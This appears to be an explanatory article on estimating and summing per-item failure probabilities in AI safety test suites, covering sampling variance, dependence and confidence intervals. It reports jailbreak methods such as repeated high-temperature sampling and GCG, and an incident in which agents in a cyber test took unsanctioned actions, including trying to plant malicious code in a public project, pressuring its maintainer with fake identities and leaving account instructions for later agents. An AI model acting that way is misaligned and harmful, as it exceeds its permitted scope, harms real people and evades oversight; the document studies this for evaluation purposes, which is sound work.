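# Expected failure counts in AI safety test suites: estimating and adding up the probability that a model fails each item

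## Items, failures and the probability of failing an item

A safety test suite is a collection of prompts or tasks that evaluators give to an AI model to find out how often it misbehaves. Developers run these suites before they release a model, and academic groups and government institutes run them too. The usual result is the percentage of prompts or tasks on which the model behaved acceptably in one run. An evaluator can also estimate the probability that the model misbehaves on each prompt or task, and add these probabilities to get an expected number of failures. This number can be more informative than the percentage, but only to a reader who knows what event each probability refers to.

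An item is one prompt, conversation or task in a suite, with a rule for what counts as a failure. In HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used collections, a typical item is a request for something harmful, such as help with a fraud, and the model fails by complying. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that sound risky, and the model fails these by refusing.

A draw is one response that the model generates for one item. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another language model, then decides whether the draw breaks the item's rule. The choice of grader can change the measured failure rate considerably. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models, with each request worded five ways. A simple program that searched the responses for set phrases flagged fewer than 1% as unsafe.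 Their language-model grader, which agreed closely with a human annotator on a subset, flagged an average of 8 to 13%, depending on the wording.

The raw pass rate is the share of graded draws that passed, without any modelling. The raw failure rate is one minus the raw pass rate.

### Why one prompt gets more than one response

A language model produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the most probable tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. An early token can determine whether a response opens with a refusal or with instructions,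 so at temperatures above zero the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on another.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. He sent 876 harmful prompts to each of four small open-weight models twenty times, using five random seeds (starting numbers for the random picks) at each of four temperatures. A language model then labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once on 18 to 28% of the prompts, which a single draw per prompt could not have shown. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures, but at temperature 1.0 alone, changing the seed still changed the label on 12 to 24% of prompts.

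Let X_i = 1 if a draw for item i fails and X_i = 0 if it passes. The item's failure probability is p_i = P(X_i = 1) under stated conditions. For a single prompt, *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) writes this as the sum of the probabilities of all responses, up to some length, that the grader counts as harmful. The probability of each response is the product of its token probabilities. Nobody can compute the whole sum, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, but it defines the quantity that an estimate should approximate.

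The stated conditions are part of the definition of p_i. They include the wording, the temperature, the length limit, the grader's rule, the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation) and the exact version of the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may silently change the version behind a model's name. A p_i measured before such a change describes a model that can no longer be queried.

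### A suite of 200 items

An invented suite makes the arithmetic concrete. It has 200 items of three kinds, and the probabilities are frequencies over repeated draws.

| Number of items | p_i for each | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 8.00 |
| **200** | | **9.32** |

The expected failure count is 9.32, which is 4.66% of 200. Each run has a whole number of failures, perhaps 7 in one and 11 in the next, and the average over many runs approaches 9.32.

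Twenty items account for 86% of that total, but a single run is a poor way to find them because, on average, 12 of the 20 pass. A single run also does little to distinguish items with a failure probability of 0.001 from those with a failure probability of 0.02. Both kinds pass nearly every time, although the latter fail twenty times as often.

### What "the probability of failing this item" can mean

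An evaluator who writes 0.40 next to an item could mean at least four different things, and these lead to different totals.

The most literal reading of a failure probability is a frequency over repeated draws. If the probability is 0.4, about 400 of 1,000 responses to the same prompt under the same settings will fail. Educational testing has long had a similar concept, the "true score" of classical test theory, which Truong and Koyejo (2025) describe in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford draft textbook, as the expected value of a test score over hypothetical repetitions. Under this reading, the sum of the probabilities is the average number of failures per run, over many runs of the same 200 prompts under the same settings.

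An item may also stand for a request that people phrase in many ways. Then 0.40 can be a frequency over wordings. Each wording has its own failure probability, and p_i is the average of these, weighted by how often each wording occurs. The sum becomes the average number of requests that fail when every run draws a new wording for each request. This requires a distribution of wordings, which is hard to obtain. Zhou and colleagues state that their five forms are not a sample from any defined population. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) partly addresses the problem by testing groups of paraphrases with the same intent instead of isolated prompts, but the paraphrases still lack weights that reflect what users type.

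A third possibility is that 0.40 expresses the evaluator's degree of belief about one particular outcome, which may already exist. Suppose the model has produced a file of responses that nobody has graded yet. The responses are fixed, but an evaluator who has seen 40% failures on similar items has good reason to assign 0.40 to this one. The sum of these probabilities over all items is then the number of failures the evaluator expects to find in the file. Two evaluators with different evidence can expect different totals for the same file without either making an arithmetic mistake. They can later compare their probabilities with the grades on many items to see whose match the observed failure frequencies.

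Finally, someone worried about a persistent attacker will care about the chance of at least one failure in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and p_i is constant, that chance is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of items that fail at least once. With ten attempts per item, the same per-draw probabilities that gave 9.32 for the invented suite give about 32 such items.

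### A model that always answers the same way

Some systems always return the same response to a given prompt. For such a system, the failure frequency over repeated draws is 0 or 1 on each item, so the expected failure count is a whole number and every run reproduces it. A failure probability of 0.40 could then be a degree of belief or a frequency over wordings, but not a frequency over repeated draws.

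Confusing these can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose an evaluator has not yet run a deterministic model on the 20 worst items in the suite, but similar items have failed 40% of the time. The evaluator rightly expects 8 failures. If the model in fact always fails 7 of the items and never fails the other 13, the forecast of 8 was still reasonable, and exactly 7 items will fail whether the evaluator makes one attempt per item or ten. But an evaluator who puts 0.40 into the at-least-once formula with k = 10 gets 0.994 per item, and so forecasts nearly 20 failing items. The formula requires the chance of failure on each fresh attempt, whereas the 0.40 here describes the evaluator's uncertainty about an outcome that is the same on every attempt.

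Determinism also depends as much on the decoding settings as on the model. Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests, and none of the models failed any of them under greedy decoding. They then estimated how much probability each model assigned to harmful responses by following only the most likely tokens at each step. The estimate was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Because the method leaves out less likely branches, these figures are lower bounds for responses of the length it covers, barring grader mistakes. A p_i of 0 at temperature zero therefore does not show that p_i is 0 for a product that samples at temperature 0.7.

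### A model that varies at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different responses to the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives the fullest explanation. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which its low-level routines add numbers depends on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is selected, and the responses differ from that point on.

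The lab asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 responses to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical.

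*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) states that the cause is numerical and not stochastic, and anyone who knew the full contents of every batch could in principle predict the output. An outside evaluator doesn't know them, so for the evaluator the server's load works like a random input, and p_i is the frequency of failure over the loads that the server experiences. We can therefore still interpret p_i in terms of repeated draws, provided that we include load in the list of conditions. However, draws requested within the same quiet minute may share similar batches, so a thousand of them could amount to fewer than a thousand independent trials, and the at-least-once formula would then be inaccurate as well.

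How much this variation matters for safety depends on whether it changes the verdict or only the wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs at temperature zero about a quarter of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that 98% of repeated DeepSeek-V3 responses differed in wording. But when they repeated each of their 370 requests five times for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, no request that had passed produced an unsafe response on a repeat. Larsen found that verdicts changed at temperature zero on 5 to 12% of prompts. However, his models were smaller, and he used three labels instead of just safe and unsafe, which gives a verdict more ways to change. Some of the changes also came from the grader, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model that were due to grader noise alone.

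These results are probably compatible. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation barely changes token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but noticeably changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model with a very high probability of refusing an item will refuse it under any load, while its response to a borderline item may vary. So at temperature zero, p_i is likely to be at or very near 0 or 1 for most items in a typical suite, and an evaluator can find the minority in between only by repeating the draws.

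### A harmless rewording that changes the probability

Rewording an item is a bigger problem because it can change p_i a lot without changing the request. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that replacing one well-chosen word with a synonym in harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models.

A model might fail an item with probability 0.02 as the suite words it and 0.40 when one word is replaced by a synonym. Under the repeated-draw reading, the two wordings are separate items, each with its own p_i, and the suite contains only one of them. Under the wordings reading, the item's probability depends on how often users choose each wording. If a tenth of users choose the second, the probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058. If the same holds for all 60 of the middle items in the invented suite, the expected count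 rises from 9.32 to 11.6, although the model has not changed. An evaluator who treats the probability as a degree of belief should use 0.02 or 0.40 once they know which wording was used, and a value in between before that. An attacker who tries each wording once succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.60, or about 0.41, if the two attempts are independent.

Zhou and colleagues prefer this last kind of count, which includes every request that fails under at least one wording. They argue that safety tests have no correct answer towards which the wordings could average out. Their choice seems right for malicious users, who pick their words, but wrong for ordinary users, who type whatever comes to mind and so face the average failure rate across wordings.

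### The items in the suite and the population behind them

All four readings concern a single item. The evaluator also has to choose which items the conclusion is about. These may be just the 200 items in the suite, as when an evaluator compares two models on the same published suite. Or the 200 may represent a much larger population, such as all the fraudulent requests that a product could receive. The fixed-set failure rate is the average of the p_i, (p_1 + … + p_n)/n, while the population rate is the average of p over the whole population. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for capability tests under the names benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

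The best estimate is often the same number whether the target is a fixed set of items or a population, but the uncertainty differs. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) explains that the spread of the p_i is not sampling noise for a fixed set, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. The spread does count as sampling noise when the target is a population.

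The invented suite shows how large the difference can be. If an evaluator knew all 200 probabilities exactly, the fixed-set rate would be 4.66%, with no uncertainty. But if the 200 items are a random sample from a large population, the population rate is still uncertain, because another sample of the same size might contain 14 or 27 of the dangerous items instead of 20. The p_i have a standard deviation of about 0.118, and dividing by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 0.84 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the population rate is therefore 3.0% to 6.3%. Narrowing this interval requires more items, not more draws per item. The interval also assumes random sampling, which is rare in safety work because people tend to write or keep items that they expect a model to fail.

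### Attack success rates as estimates

Much of the field reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to make the model misbehave succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate estimates a probability, and that two rates are worth comparing only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing.

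They start from an invented case in which one attack scores 0.65 and another 0.40. These scores describe two sets of responses, but concluding that the first attack is better requires generalizing beyond those responses, as a drug trial generalizes to future patients. A trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one could not show which treatment was better, however many patients it enrolled.

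On this account, a rate estimates an attack success probability, which a researcher defines by specifying a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, the conditions of the attack, and how the results of several attempts combine into one verdict per goal. To compare rates, it must make sense to compare the probabilities they estimate (conceptual coherence), and the rates must be valid measurements of those probabilities.

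Their main example of incoherence is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported 89% success for its own method on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG, an established method. GCG spends 500 steps refining a string of characters to append to the request, and the study then took a single response per request. The new method left the request unchanged and drew 8 responses under each of 49 decoding settings. A scoring model chose the most promising of the 392 responses, and the grader judged only that one. But a request with a failure probability of just 0.01 per draw has a 0.98 probability of at least one failure in 392 independent draws. The 89% figure was close to an at-least-once probability and the 31% figure to a single-draw probability, so the gap between them is little evidence of which method is stronger.

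Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, with 49 draws per request at every setting. The single-draw success rate stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the at-least-once rate climbed with temperature. Histograms of the per-request probabilities show why. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others moved from practically zero to slightly above it. The average barely changed, but over 49 draws a request with a small success probability is far more likely to succeed at least once than a request with practically none. In a further test, they sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, fifty times each at temperature 2.0, and reached an at-least-once rate of 0.83. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had scored 0.88 on that model. The two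 figures are not strictly comparable because the graders differed, but plain repetition is evidently a strong baseline. Llama 2 is an old model, and the exact numbers will not transfer to current ones, although the same arithmetic will apply.

To check validity, they examine a set of supposedly harmful prompts whose creators had reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a category called Political Activities. They judge that complying with one of the category's ten prompts would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy, that seven are borderline and that two are not violations. A high failure rate on such items is mostly due to the items rather than the model. Graders create a similar problem when they misjudge one model's responses more often than another's.

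If two models face the same 200 items with the same settings, number of attempts and reliable grader, an evaluator can still say which failed less often on those items without describing any wider population of goals. In the paper's terms, the goal distribution is then the suite itself with equal weights. The paper presents its two requirements as sufficient for a meaningful comparison, and it exempts red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. Its argument is strongest against inferring "is safer" from "failed less often here", and against comparisons across papers, where it found that definitions of the rate were frequently ambiguous and that the released code often left out the calculation. The invented suite gives 9.32 failures with one draw per item and about 32 failing items with ten. A reader who saw those two totals in separate papers, with no mention of the number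 of draws, could easily think they came from different models.

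## Adding the probabilities: the expected count, its spread and dependence

The expected failure count for a suite is the sum of its p_i, whether or not failures on different items are related. We also need to know whether failures tend to occur together to work out how far a single run may stray from that average, or how likely it is to have no failures. In practice the p_i are estimates, and one mistake can affect many of them, but we first treat them as known to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

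### Why the expected count is a sum

X_i is 1 if item i fails and 0 if it passes, so its average over many runs is 1 × p_i + 0 × (1 − p_i) = p_i. The number of failures in a run is S = X_1 + … + X_n. To find the average of S, list every possible pattern of passes and failures across the n items, multiply the number of failures in each pattern by the pattern's probability, and add the results:

E[S] = Σ P(pattern) × (X_1 + … + X_n)

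Now collect the terms item by item. The terms for item i add up to the total probability of all the patterns in which item i fails, which is p_i. Therefore

E[S] = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n

The proof never multiplies one item's probability by another's, which is the step that would require independence. Mathematicians call this property linearity of expectation.

If two items each have a failure probability of 0.40, the average number of failures per run is 0.8, however the failures are related. If the items fail independently, both fail in 16% of runs and exactly one fails in 48%, so the average is 2 × 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.8. If they always fail together, both fail in 40% of runs and neither fails in the rest, so the average is 2 × 0.40 = 0.8. If they never fail together, exactly one fails in 80% of runs, so the average is 0.8.

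So the invented suite's expected total is still 9.32 even if a single trick causes every failure among the 20 worst items. Likewise, the difference between two models' expected counts is the average difference between their failure counts, even if both models tend to fail the same items.

### The spread when items fail independently

The variance of X_i, which measures how much it varies around its average, is p_i(1 − p_i). An item that always fails or never fails contributes nothing, and an item with p_i = 0.5 contributes the most. When items fail independently, their variances add:

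Var(S) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

| Number of items | p_i for each | Expected failures | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 8.00 | 4.80 |
| **200** | | **9.32** | **6.10** |

The standard deviation is the square root of 6.10, or 2.47 failures.

If failures are independent across items, S follows a Poisson-binomial distribution. Its probabilities have no short formula, but a computer can calculate them by adding one item at a time. After item i, the probability of k failures is (1 − p_i) times the previous probability of k failures, plus p_i times the previous probability of k − 1 failures. For 200 items this takes a fraction of a second. About 96% of runs of the invented suite have between 5 and 14 failures, and about 2% have 15 or more.

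Many evaluators would instead use the binomial distribution, which assumes that all 200 items have the same failure probability. With the same mean, that probability is 0.0466, the variance is 200 × 0.0466 × 0.9534 = 8.89 and the standard deviation is 2.98. This overstates the variation between runs of the suite by about a fifth. The general relation is

Σ p_i(1 − p_i) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (p_i − p̄)²

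where p̄ is the average of the p_i. The more the items differ from one another, the less the total varies. In the extreme case of 9 items that always fail and 191 that never do, it doesn't vary at all.

The binomial figure is correct if every run uses 200 new items, drawn at random from a large population with the same mix. The count then varies both because the model's outcome on a given item is random and because the items differ. The random outcomes contribute a variance of 6.10 and the choice of items contributes 2.79, for a total of 8.89. For an evaluator who wants to know whether a change of two failures between runs of a fixed suite is just noise, the relevant standard deviation is 2.47, the square root of 6.10.

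### The Poisson approximation and its error

The Poisson distribution is a simpler approximation that needs only the expected count, λ, so readers can use it even when that is the only figure published. It gives k failures a probability of e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, and it is close to the Poisson-binomial when items fail independently and every p_i is small.

The statistician Lucien Le Cam proved in 1960 that for any statement about the count, such as "no failures" or "at least three", the Poisson probability differs from the true one by at most Σ p_i².

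Comparing a single item with a Poisson variable of the same mean p shows why. The Poisson variable equals 1 with probability p e^(−p), slightly less than the item's p, and occasionally equals 2 or more, which a single item's failure count cannot. The probabilities that the two distributions give any event differ by at most p(1 − e^(−p)), which is at most p². Each item can therefore be paired with a Poisson variable that disagrees with it at most p_i² of the time. These Poisson variables add up to a Poisson variable with mean λ, and this total can differ from the failure count only in a run where at least one pair disagrees.

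For the 180 items with low probabilities, the expected count is 1.32 and the sum of squares is 120 × 0.001² + 60 × 0.02² = 0.024. This sum limits the error of the Poisson approximation, so any probability it gives for the number of failures among these items is within 2.4 percentage points of the true value. For the chance of no failures, the error is only 0.3 percentage points (26.7%, against a true value of 26.4%).

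Each item at 0.40 adds 0.16 to the sum of squares, so including all 20 raises it to 3.22. The bound then excludes nothing, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The approximation is also poor, putting the chance of 15 or more failures at 5% instead of 2% and the chance of no failures at about 1 in 11,000 instead of 1 in 104,000. An evaluator can still treat the failure count for the other 180 items as Poisson and compute the 20 exactly, which keeps the error within 2.4 percentage points. This is useful when a suite has thousands of items that the model rarely fails and the evaluator knows the sum of their failure probabilities better than the individual values.

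### The chance of any failure

For the most serious kinds of failure, one is too many, and the evaluator wants P(S ≥ 1). Consider a quantity that is 1 in runs with at least one failure and 0 in clean runs. It never exceeds S, because S is at least 1 whenever anything fails. Its average therefore cannot exceed the average of S:

P(S ≥ 1) ≤ E[S]

The chance of at least one failure is never more than the expected count, however the items depend on each other. The 120 safest items in the invented suite have an expected count of 0.12, so the chance that at least one of them fails is at most 12%. If they fail independently, the chance is 11.3%, and if they all fail together, it is 0.1%. It can't be lower than 0.1%, because it is at least as large as the largest single p_i.

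The bound is useful when the expected count is well below 1. If each of 1,000 tasks has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous outcome, the chance of any disaster in one pass through them is at most 0.1%, however the tasks are related. For the whole invented suite, the bound is 9.32, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

By a similar argument, P(S ≥ k) ≤ E[S]/k, which is known as Markov's inequality. For the invented suite, this means the probability of 20 or more failures is at most 47%. If the items fail independently, the probability is below 1 in 10,000. Assuming independence gives a much more precise estimate, but that estimate may be wrong by orders of magnitude if the assumption is false.

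### What dependence does to the spread

When failures are related, the variance gains a term for every pair of items:

Var(S) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) + 2 Σ Cov(X_i, X_j), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

The covariance of two items is the probability that both fail minus p_i p_j, the probability that both would fail if they were independent. It is positive when failures tend to occur together and negative when they tend to exclude one another. If all n items have the same probability p and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes

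Var(S) = n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Take 100 items with a failure probability of 0.05 each. The expected count is 5 in every row below.

| How failures are related | Standard deviation | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.2 | 0.6% |
| Correlation of 0.05 between every pair | 5.3 | 17% or 44% in two models described below |
| All fail together or none does | 21.8 | 95% |

If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.05, the covariances among 100 items contribute about five times as much to the variance of the failure count as the items' own variances do, because 100 items form 4,950 pairs. The effect on any one pair is too small to notice by watching those two items, since the chance that both fail rises only from 0.25% to 0.49%.

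The correlation between pairs of items determines the standard deviation of the failure count but not the chance of a run with no failures. Suppose the 100 items share a failure rate that changes from run to run, following a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1). If the mean rate is 5% and the correlation is 0.05, 17% of runs have no failures. If the shared rate is instead about 0.1% in half of the runs and 9.9% in the other half, the mean and the correlation are the same, but 44% of runs have no failures.

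The last row of the table is the most misleading for someone who runs the suite only once. No items fail in 19 runs out of 20, and every item fails in the remaining run. The expected count of 5 is correct, although no run has 5 failures.

Negative dependence makes the total vary less than it would if the items were independent. Suppose a grader always marks the worst five responses in a 100-item run as failures, and each item is equally likely to be among them. Then every p_i is 0.05, and every run has exactly 5 failures. Negative dependence is rare in safety testing, where positive dependence is the usual problem.

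### Where dependence comes from

If an evaluator sends each item in a separate conversation and keeps every condition fixed, failures on different items are practically independent, even when the items resemble each other. Two prompts built from the same template may both have p_i = 0.40, but a failure on one does not make a failure on the other more likely. Failures become dependent when something the items share changes between runs, or when the evaluator does not know its value.

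Templates are the most common example. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that benchmark builders generate safety prompts from a limited set of templates and groups of paraphrases. A model that fails one prompt is therefore more likely to fail others from the same template or group. If the next version of the model has learned to refuse a template, its probability of failure falls on all the items built from that template at once. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists topic clusters and near-duplicates as other sources of dependence in ordinary capability benchmarks.

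A system prompt can have the same effect, since adding one sentence to it may change the model's behaviour on every item. So can an attack that works on many requests. Suppose the 20 worst items in the invented suite all use one type of attack, with a fresh version for each run. Half of the versions succeed on each of these items with probability 0.8, and the rest never succeed. Each of the 20 items still has a failure probability of 0.40, and the expected count for the suite is still 9.32. But a run has about 17 failures on average if its version works and between 1 and 2 if it doesn't. The standard deviation rises from 2.47 to 8.2, and counts near the average of 9 become unusual.

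AI agents can create dependence more directly. They act over many steps and can change their surroundings, so what one agent does can alter the situation another agent meets.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a case of this kind in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, staff gave agents a security challenge on simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. They ran it 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

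AISI gives the number of runs and actions for the two models involved, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the runs used its own model, Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

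The average is 0.16 actions per run, but only 8% of runs had any. This fits the rule that the chance of any failure cannot exceed the expected count. If the 19 actions had fallen on the 122 runs independently and at random, they would have affected between 17 and 18 runs on average, instead of 10.

Part of the gap comes from pooling models that behave differently. If we scatter 17 actions at random over the Mythos 5 runs and 2 over the GPT-5.6 Sol runs, the average number of affected runs falls to about 16. By this measure, differences between the models explain roughly a fifth of the clustering. Most of the clustering occurs within runs. AISI writes that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Creating a fake identity and using it to lobby a maintainer are two steps of one plan, so the total also depends on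 how finely the investigators divided a plan into actions, which makes the number of affected runs a more reliable figure.

Even the runs were not fully independent. Some shared a misconfigured prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Treating Mythos 5's 43 runs as independent trials gives a standard 95% interval of 11% to 35% for the chance of unsanctioned action in a run. Because the runs were not independent, the real uncertainty is probably greater. The interval also applies only to this challenge, with the internet open and the filters off.

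### Resampling whole families

The design effect measures how much such clustering increases the variance. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. This is the factor in square brackets in the variance formula above, applied to families instead of the whole suite. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9. In families of 25 it is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are about as informative as 290 independent ones.

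Even tiny correlations matter when families are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* treats the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, as clusters of about 859 questions each. At that size, a correlation of 0.001 would nearly double the variance.

Safety suites often record which family an item belongs to. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrupted memories change an agent's later decisions. They had a language model write 300 scenario families, kept 235 and used a program to turn these into 1,016 test cases, about 4 per family. Those cases would be equivalent to about 760 independent ones if the within-family correlation were 0.1, and about 380 if it were 0.5.

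*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) handles suites without such records by grouping prompts by their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning). It reports dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks. It takes the number of groups as the effective number of independent prompts, but this matches the design-effect formula only when ρ = 1. If prompts in a group sometimes behave differently, the count is too low.

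An evaluator can estimate the spread without choosing a value for ρ by resampling whole families, a method known as the cluster bootstrap. If the suite has 40 families, the evaluator draws 40 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps every item of each family drawn. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of items in that resample, which varies because families differ in size. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting rates estimates how much the failure rate would change if the suite had contained other families of the same kind.

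Resampling single items instead would treat related results as independent evidence. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) addresses this problem in a test where several versions of each item share a starting record. It resamples items together with all their versions, because resampling the versions individually would make the intervals too narrow.

The earlier calculation for the invented suite treated its 200 items as a random sample and gave a standard error of 0.84 percentage points for the population rate, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 6.3%. If the items form 40 families of five, and every member of a family has the same failure probability, the sample contains only 40 independent pieces of information about the population. The standard error is then 0.118/√40, or 1.87 points, and the interval widens to about 1.0% to 8.3%.

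In real tests, the effect of clustering can be large or small. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) resampled pairings of models and then the runs within each pairing. Its intervals were roughly 1.5 times as wide as when it resampled the runs independently. By contrast, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resampled the 57 subjects of MMLU, an older knowledge test, and found that the standard error for the top-ranked model rose only from 0.00402 to 0.00414. This is weak evidence that subjects don't matter, because the score also included other benchmarks, whose items the analysis still treated as independent. But it does show that evaluators should measure the effect of clustering instead of assuming it is large.

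The method works badly with few families. Suppose the invented suite consists of ten templates with 20 items each, and all the dangerous items come from one template. About 35% of the resamples will leave out that template, and the evaluator will have learned almost nothing about how common such templates are. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the cluster bootstrap and related formulas give standard errors that are too small in such cases, and that many benchmarks draw on only 2 to 10 sources. Statisticians have developed corrections that help, but these still rely on the sources in the sample. Resampling also cannot detect a feature that every family shares. For instance, all of MemForm's families follow the same scaffold, so resampling them cannot show how the results would change under a different one.

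Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested a possible alternative on simulated data. They generated results for clustered questions, such as several questions about one passage of text, and checked how often intervals at 95% and other confidence levels contained the true success rate. In small data sets, intervals based on the usual standard error contained it too rarely, as did those based on a standard error adjusted for clusters. Only a Bayesian model, in which each cluster has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution, worked at every size. The comparison favours this method because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. The method still addresses the right problem, because it allows for more variation between clusters than a small number of them happens to show. With only two or three families, though, the answer will depend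 heavily on the model's assumptions, and an evaluator would do better to report each family's failures separately.

### Which conclusions need independence

The figures in this table refer to the invented suite, with its 200 probabilities taken as exact.

| Conclusion | Does it need independence? |
|---|---|
| The expected count is the sum of the p_i (9.32) | No |
| One model's expected count exceeds another's by the difference of their sums | No |
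| The chance of any failure is at most the expected count (12% for the 120 safest items) | No |
| The chance of 20 or more failures is at most 9.32/20, or 47% | No |
| The standard deviation is the square root of Σ p_i(1 − p_i) (2.47) | Only in part: the covariances must add up to zero |
| The chance of a clean run is the product of the (1 − p_i) (about 1 in 104,000) | Yes |
| The chance of 15 or more failures is about 2% | Yes |
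| The Poisson approximation is within Σ p_i² of the truth | Yes, and the p_i must be small for the bound to be useful |
| The standard error for a wider population is 0.84 points | Yes, between the sampled items; if they come in families, the evaluator must resample whole families, which must be independent of each other |

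## Estimating an item's probability by repeated sampling

The invented suite came with exact failure probabilities, but a real evaluator has to estimate them. The most direct way is to sample many responses to the same item under the same conditions and count the failures. This works well for an item that the model fails 40% of the time, but poorly for one that it fails once in 10,000 responses. A suite may contain hundreds of these rare-failure items, and if their estimates all err slightly in the same direction, the total can be badly wrong.

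### An interval for one item

If k of n independent draws fail, the natural estimate of p_i is k/n. Over many repetitions it is right on average, but a single set of 100 draws is compatible with a range of values. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives this range without approximation. Its upper limit is the p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time:

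Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.025, with the sum running from j = 0 to k

The lower limit is the p at which k or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. Intervals built this way contain the true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever that probability is. Because k must be a whole number, they usually contain it more than 95% of the time, so they are a little wider than necessary.

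When no sample fails, the lower limit is 0, so evaluators often assign the whole 5% allowed error to the upper limit. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This upper limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 100 passes with no failures, the limit is 0.0295.

An estimate of exactly 0 is hard to believe after only 100 draws. Jeffreys smoothing avoids this by adding half a failure and half a pass to the data, so k failures in n draws give an estimate of (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). This is the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior, a distribution weighted toward 0 and 1.

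| Failures in 100 draws | Raw estimate | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Jeffreys mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.036 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.070 | 0.025 |
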